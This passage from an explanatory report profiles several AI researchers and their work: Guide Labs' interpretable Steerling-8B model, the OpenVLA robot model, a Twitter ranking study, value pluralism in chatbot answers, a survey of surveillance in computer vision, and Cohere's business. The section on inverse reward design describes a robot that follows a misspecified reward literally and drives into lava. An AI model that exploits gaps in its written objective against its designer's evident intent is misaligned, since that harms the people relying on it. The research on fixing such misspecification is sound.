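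The company's main attempt to do this is a language model with eight billion parameters, which it released in February 2026. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, and uses that list to give every possible token a score. Steerling-8B has an extra concept layer just before the scoring step, which rewrites the list as a sum of three parts:

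- about 33,000 known concepts, such as "state elections", which an automated system had labelled in the training data
- about 100,000 further concepts that the model discovered during training
- a residual, which is whatever is left over.

The scoring step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. If the token "diversify" has a score of 8, 3 might come from investing, 2 from risk, 2 from other concepts and 1 from the residual. Setting the risk concept to zero would lower the score to 6. On text kept out of training, concepts made up more than 84 percent of the contribution, and removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks.

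Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which used about twice the computing power, averaged 48.2 and 49.3. Steerling-8B's lead depends on one test of school mathematics, and it is slightly behind both models on the other six. Llama 3 8B, with about 16 times the computing power, averaged 60.0, and OLMo 2 7B, with about four times, averaged 67.3. All five models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

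Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) examines whether the concept layer would hold back a more powerful model. It compares models trained with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made predictions slightly worse, but by about the same amount at every size. Larger models also detected concepts more accurately, kept them more separate, routed more of each prediction through them and matched their labels better. Guide Labs therefore claims that capability and interpretability improve together. The evidence is encouraging, but the largest model in the study is still small and the measures cover only the concept layer.

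### Do the labelled concepts cause the output?

In a forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release, one user objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. Guide Labs has a fairly good answer to this objection, taken literally. The concepts feed directly into the scores, so changing one must change the scores.

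The company also tested whether the changes have the intended effect on the text. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) strengthened each of 100 concepts in turn while the model continued 20 prompts, giving 2,000 samples. As judged by another language model, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, but writing quality fell by 16 percent. In a separate safety test that Adebayo describes, suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs cut those outputs from 80 to 29 percent, a larger effect than further training on 10,000 labelled examples.

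A subtler version of the objection still applies, because forcing a concept into the text shows that it can affect the output but is weaker evidence that its label describes everything it does in normal use. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. Guide Labs acknowledges this and tries to limit it in training. The company also doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that decide which concepts to activate are as opaque as in any other language model, so a user may learn that "risk" contributed to an answer without learning why the model activated that concept.

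The claim about training data is even weaker. The February announcement said the model could trace its output to the training data that led to it, but the June report says the method finds similar passages and doesn't establish that they caused the output. Ilyas's methods address causation but require much more computation.

### How OpenVLA turns words into movement

Karamcheti's best-known work is aimed at getting useful behaviour from a model, tested mainly by whether a robot completes a task. *OpenVLA* (2024), for which Karamcheti was one of three corresponding authors, introduced a vision-language-action model that takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot" and produces a movement. The model has seven billion parameters and builds on Prismatic, an earlier model by Karamcheti and others that answers questions about images.

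Two image networks process the picture, one better at identifying objects and the other at locating them. A small network converts their output into a form that Llama 2, a language model, can process alongside the words of the instruction. Llama 2 then produces seven tokens, which specify how the robot's hand should move, turn and grip.

Language models output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the developers had to represent movements as tokens. They divided the usual range of each of the seven quantities into 256 equal steps and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary to those steps. If sideways movements usually span 5.12 centimetres, for example, each token stands for a step of 0.2 millimetres. After the robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the process repeats, about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card.

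The developers trained OpenVLA on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, using 64 processors for two weeks. They compared it with RT-2-X, a closed Google model with 55 billion parameters, on 29 tasks and two types of robot. OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher overall. The advantage came from tests on a small robot arm called WidowX; the two models were about equal on Google's own robot. RT-2-X was also better at tasks that needed general knowledge from the internet. The developers attributed OpenVLA's success to more data, more careful cleaning and the pair of image networks, so the result doesn't mean that smaller models are better in general. OpenVLA's success rate was usually below 90 percent.

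OpenVLA's openness probably mattered more than its score. Anyone could download the model and adapt it to a new robot in 10 to 15 hours on a single data-centre processor. This involved training only 1.4 percent as many parameters as full retraining, and in a small trial it worked about as well, with 68 percent success compared with 70. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA as the basis for many later models.

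Newer models have replaced much of OpenVLA's design. OpenVLA chose one action at a time and was too slow for robots that need 50 commands a second. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a successor, OpenVLA-OFT, that produces continuous movements instead of tokens and plans several actions at once. Simchowitz's work suggests that this kind of planning can help stop errors from growing. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most such systems by 2026 used smaller language models, with two to four billion parameters, and many had a separate component for generating smooth movements. OpenVLA now matters mainly as a starting point and a standard comparison. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) credits it with removing a major obstacle to reproducing research in the field.

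### Robots that ask for help

Karamcheti finished a Stanford PhD in 2025, led autonomy research at Walden Robotics, and then joined Georgia Tech as an assistant professor in 2026, according to the university's staff profile, *Siddharth Karamcheti*. The profile dates the Open Philanthropy fellowship to 2018 instead of 2019, perhaps because Karamcheti applied that year.

With the new post, Karamcheti returns to an aim from the 2019 biography, agents that collaborate with people. In an August 2026 Georgia Tech article, *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together*, Karamcheti complains that videos of robots folding laundry never have a person in them: "True human-robot collaboration is missing." Many companies want robots that succeed 99 percent of the time and need no supervision. Karamcheti argues that going from 95 to 99 percent takes far more data than going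 from 90 to 95, and that a robot could start work at 95 percent if it knew when to ask for help and learned from the answer.

At that rate, a robot doing 20 tasks a day would need help about once a day, which many people would tolerate. But the robot has to detect which task it is about to get wrong. If it often fails without detecting it, someone has to watch all 20 tasks.

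## Studies of technology in use, and a company: Milli, Kalluri and Gomez

Karamcheti's robot would have to recognise when it is about to fail. In 2017 Milli had already worked on the related problem of how a robot can recognise that its instructions don't cover its situation. Milli's later research, like Kalluri's, deals mostly with technology that people already use, such as Twitter's ranking algorithm and patented camera systems. Gomez runs Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

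### Treating instructions as evidence

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which sets how many points each outcome is worth. Reward specification is the problem of writing one that captures what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly, with a preference for dirt paths over grass. She doesn't think about lava, so the reward function has no penalty for it, and the robot may drive into it.

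Their solution is for the robot to treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot assumes that she chose a function that worked well in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so V is the same whether the designer hates lava or doesn't mind it. The written reward fits both possibilities equally well, so the robot stays uncertain about which is true.

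Suppose a short route crosses one square of lava and a longer one crosses three squares of grass worth −0.2 points each. A robot that follows its instructions literally counts lava as zero and drives through it, because 0 is better than −0.6. If the robot instead allows for lava being worth anything from −5 to +5 and plans for the worst case, it compares −5 with −0.6 and takes the grass route.

In simulations on small grids, this method made the robot much less likely to enter lava, even when it had no lava detector. The method did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to work back from the classifier's labels to the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to tell where the reward was uncertain. Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell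 and colleagues expected robots would eventually need to ask the designer. Open Philanthropy helped fund the paper, two years before it gave Milli the fellowship.

### What Twitter's algorithm promoted

A social media company also has to choose an objective, and that objective can leave out something users care about. In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. But people sometimes engage with things they would rather not see.

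Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them and hid the tweets while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed, and participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The comparison matters because a timeline might otherwise be angry only because the participant follows angry people.

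The table gives the difference between the algorithmic and chronological timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the algorithmic timeline was angrier than about 68 percent of those in the chronological one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
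| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to an opposing political group | not asked | +0.24 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. The algorithm left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to reduce those three negative emotions and increase happiness, because they thought pleasant feelings would bring users back.

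The bottom row is relevant to an interest Milli described in 2019, in choices that don't fully reflect people's preferences. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. In the study, users liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it, but slightly preferred its selection overall. The study is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm served them badly in general.

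As a possible fix, the researchers simulated ranking tweets by what people say they want, taking the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. The resulting selection was less angry, partisan and hostile, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced this problem, at least within such a small pool.

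The study covers one platform at one time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It measured their reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side. Those experiments couldn't measure how an algorithm changes what people write, so the long-run effect is still uncertain.

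### Getting varied answers from language models

Chatbot developers usually learn what people want by showing them a few answers from a model, recording which one they prefer, and training the model on those choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the answers are often too similar for the choices to reveal much. For example, some people struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the answers are secular, the developer can't learn this from people's choices.

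Their survey covered 15,000 people, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose one of four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, such as tradition against secular reasoning, or security against self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. The comparison is a little biased against the models, because they wrote freely while people chose from answers designed to differ. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

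Drawing more answers from the same model is an inefficient way to get variety. If a model gives a traditional answer 4 percent of the time, four independent answers will include at least one only about 15 percent of the time, close to the average Zhang and colleagues measured. Their alternative, negatively correlated sampling, makes each answer less likely to resemble the others in its set. They did this simply by telling one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with an answer emphasising security rose from 30 to 53 percent.

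They then trained models to favour one set of values at a time. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the trained model beat the original only about half the time, no better than chance. With the new sampling method, it won around 70 to 90 percent of the time. Another language model, GPT-4o, chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results. So the experiment is good evidence that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but it doesn't test whether real users would be happier with the chatbot.

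The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study disagreement directly. A developer could respond to disagreement by making a chatbot adapt to each user or follow some kind of vote, and the dataset can support research on either approach.

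Milli was at Cornell Tech when the Twitter study came out and has since moved to FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The February 2026 version of the Community Alignment paper lists FAIR as Milli's affiliation.

### Kalluri's question about power

Kalluri (2020), in *Don't ask if AI is good or fair*, a one-page essay in Nature, argued that researchers should ask how AI shifts power. In Kalluri's view, the words "fair" and "good" can be stretched to fit almost any system. Police forces, employers and hospitals use AI to make decisions about people who have little say in them. Most research gives these decision-makers more accurate information, and very little of it serves the people they are judging. A field that considers itself neutral will therefore tend to help those who already have power. Kalluri wanted researchers to work with the communities most affected by surveillance, give them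 funding and leadership roles, and limit ties with institutions that benefit from monitoring people.

In Liu's lending model, a bank can satisfy a fairness criterion such as demographic parity exactly and still set all the terms, with no way for borrowers to challenge them.

Shifting power away from an institution isn't always an improvement. Software that helps employers hide evidence that they underpay their staff takes power from the state, while software that finds those employers gives the state more power over companies, and many people would welcome it. Explaining why the second is better requires some idea of what is good or fair, and those are the words Kalluri wanted to get away from. Asking about power therefore works better alongside the usual questions than in place of them.

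### How much computer vision is surveillance?

Kalluri's largest study applies this thinking to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers published at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published a later version in 2025.

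Six researchers read 100 of the papers, and one patent citing each, line by line. They recorded the most specific kind of data about people that each document aimed to extract. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
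| Places people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "objects", "images" and so on | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90 percent of papers and 86 percent of patents. For the full collection, the team listed words that indicate the targeting of people or their surroundings, checked each word against ten random patents, and counted any patent containing at least one of the words as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited by any patent, 50 percent of those from the 1990s and 79 percent of those from the 2010s were cited by a surveillance patent.

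The number of papers linked to surveillance rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that increase comes from growth in the number of papers that patents cite, from 664 to 2,327. If the share linked to surveillance had stayed at 50 percent, the number of such papers would still have grown to three and a half times its earlier level. The change in the share is therefore better evidence that the field has shifted towards people.

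Whether all this is surveillance depends on the definition. Kalluri and colleagues use a broad one from surveillance studies, which covers gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people, individually or as groups. A car that brakes for a pedestrian has to detect a person, and software that maps a road analyses a place people use, but most people wouldn't call either surveillance. A company may also never build the invention it claims in a patent, and a citation doesn't prove that the invention depends on the paper.

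One argument for the broad definition is that the same detector can often serve a car or a police camera. Another, made by Kalluri and colleagues, is that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. They also relied on uses that the papers and patents describe, so a researcher can't easily dismiss the results as unforeseeable misuse. The count also misses some surveillance. According to *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the published literature excludes classified research and unpublished work in industry. The study gives strong evidence that computer vision is mainly about people, but it doesn't establish how much of the field ends up in systems that track people against their interests.

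The team also objected to the field's habit of calling people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but tiny print in a figure showed that its classes included "person sitting". Co-author Myra Cheng told 404 Media for its article *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that such language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. "Object" is a standard technical term and probably not often meant to hide anything, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell what a paper is for.

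The fellowship paid for part of this research, according to *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a Scimex press release about the 2025 article. The release also gives Kalluri's affiliation as Stanford, where Kalluri was already a student in 2019.

### The transformer

Two years before the fellowship, Gomez co-wrote one of the most influential papers in AI, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), with Ashish Vaswani and six others. It introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all leading language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list with information from other tokens, using a weighting called attention. In the sentence "The cup fell off the table and it broke", for example, the network might update "it" by giving "cup" a weight of 0.7, "table" 0.2 and the remaining words 0.1 between them. Earlier language networks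 mostly read one word after another, but a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, so developers could train much larger models on much more text. Gomez, then an intern at Google, worked with Łukasz Kaiser on the software for the experiments. According to the paper, this software greatly improved the results.

### Cohere

Gomez founded Cohere in 2019 with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang. All three had studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Cohere is far larger than Guide Labs, the company Adebayo runs. It sells mainly to businesses and governments. Customers can run its models on their own computers, which appeals to those who don't want to send confidential data to an American technology company.

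In April 2026 Cohere announced a plan to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha, and the two signed the agreement on 16 September. The merged company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). The deal still needed regulatory approval when it was signed (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that Aleph Alpha had already stopped developing frontier models to concentrate on software, and that its 2023 revenue was under €1 million. Cohere was therefore probably more interested in European customers and investors than in Aleph Alpha's sales. The same article puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, at $240 million in 2026.

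On 29 October Cohere announced the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, about $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*, puts the company's valuation at $20.5 billion before the new money and C$35.7 billion (about $25.5 billion) after it, apparently counting the full round. The valuation before the new money is about three times that of a year earlier. Cohere said its recurring revenue had grown by more than 165 percent in the year to September and that it had 300 customers. The companies of Schwarz Group, a large European retailer, led the round with $600 million. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion, and Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030.

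The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, justified the investment partly on the grounds that the most powerful AI is concentrated in very few companies and countries. Kalluri also argues about power, but her argument is different from his. Cohere's growth may shift some power from American AI companies to Canada, Europe and large corporate customers, but it does much less for the people those customers make decisions about.

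In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Gomez told the Guardian that existential risks deserved study but that public debate about them could distract politicians from nearer harms such as mass-produced misinformation. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was mainly worried about much more capable future systems when it chose the fellows. A government can in principle work on both problems, but the two positions lead to different priorities.

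Cohere has nevertheless made formal commitments on severe risks. In May 2024 it was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Cohere published its framework in February 2025. It focuses mostly on security and on harms likely to arise when businesses use Cohere's models. That fits the company's customers and Gomez's stated priorities, but it is quite different from the loss of control that concerned Open Philanthropy.

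In 2022 the company also started a research laboratory, Cohere For AI, which it later renamed Cohere Labs. In the laboratory's best-known project, Aya, about 3,000 volunteer researchers from 119 countries built an open language model covering 101 languages.
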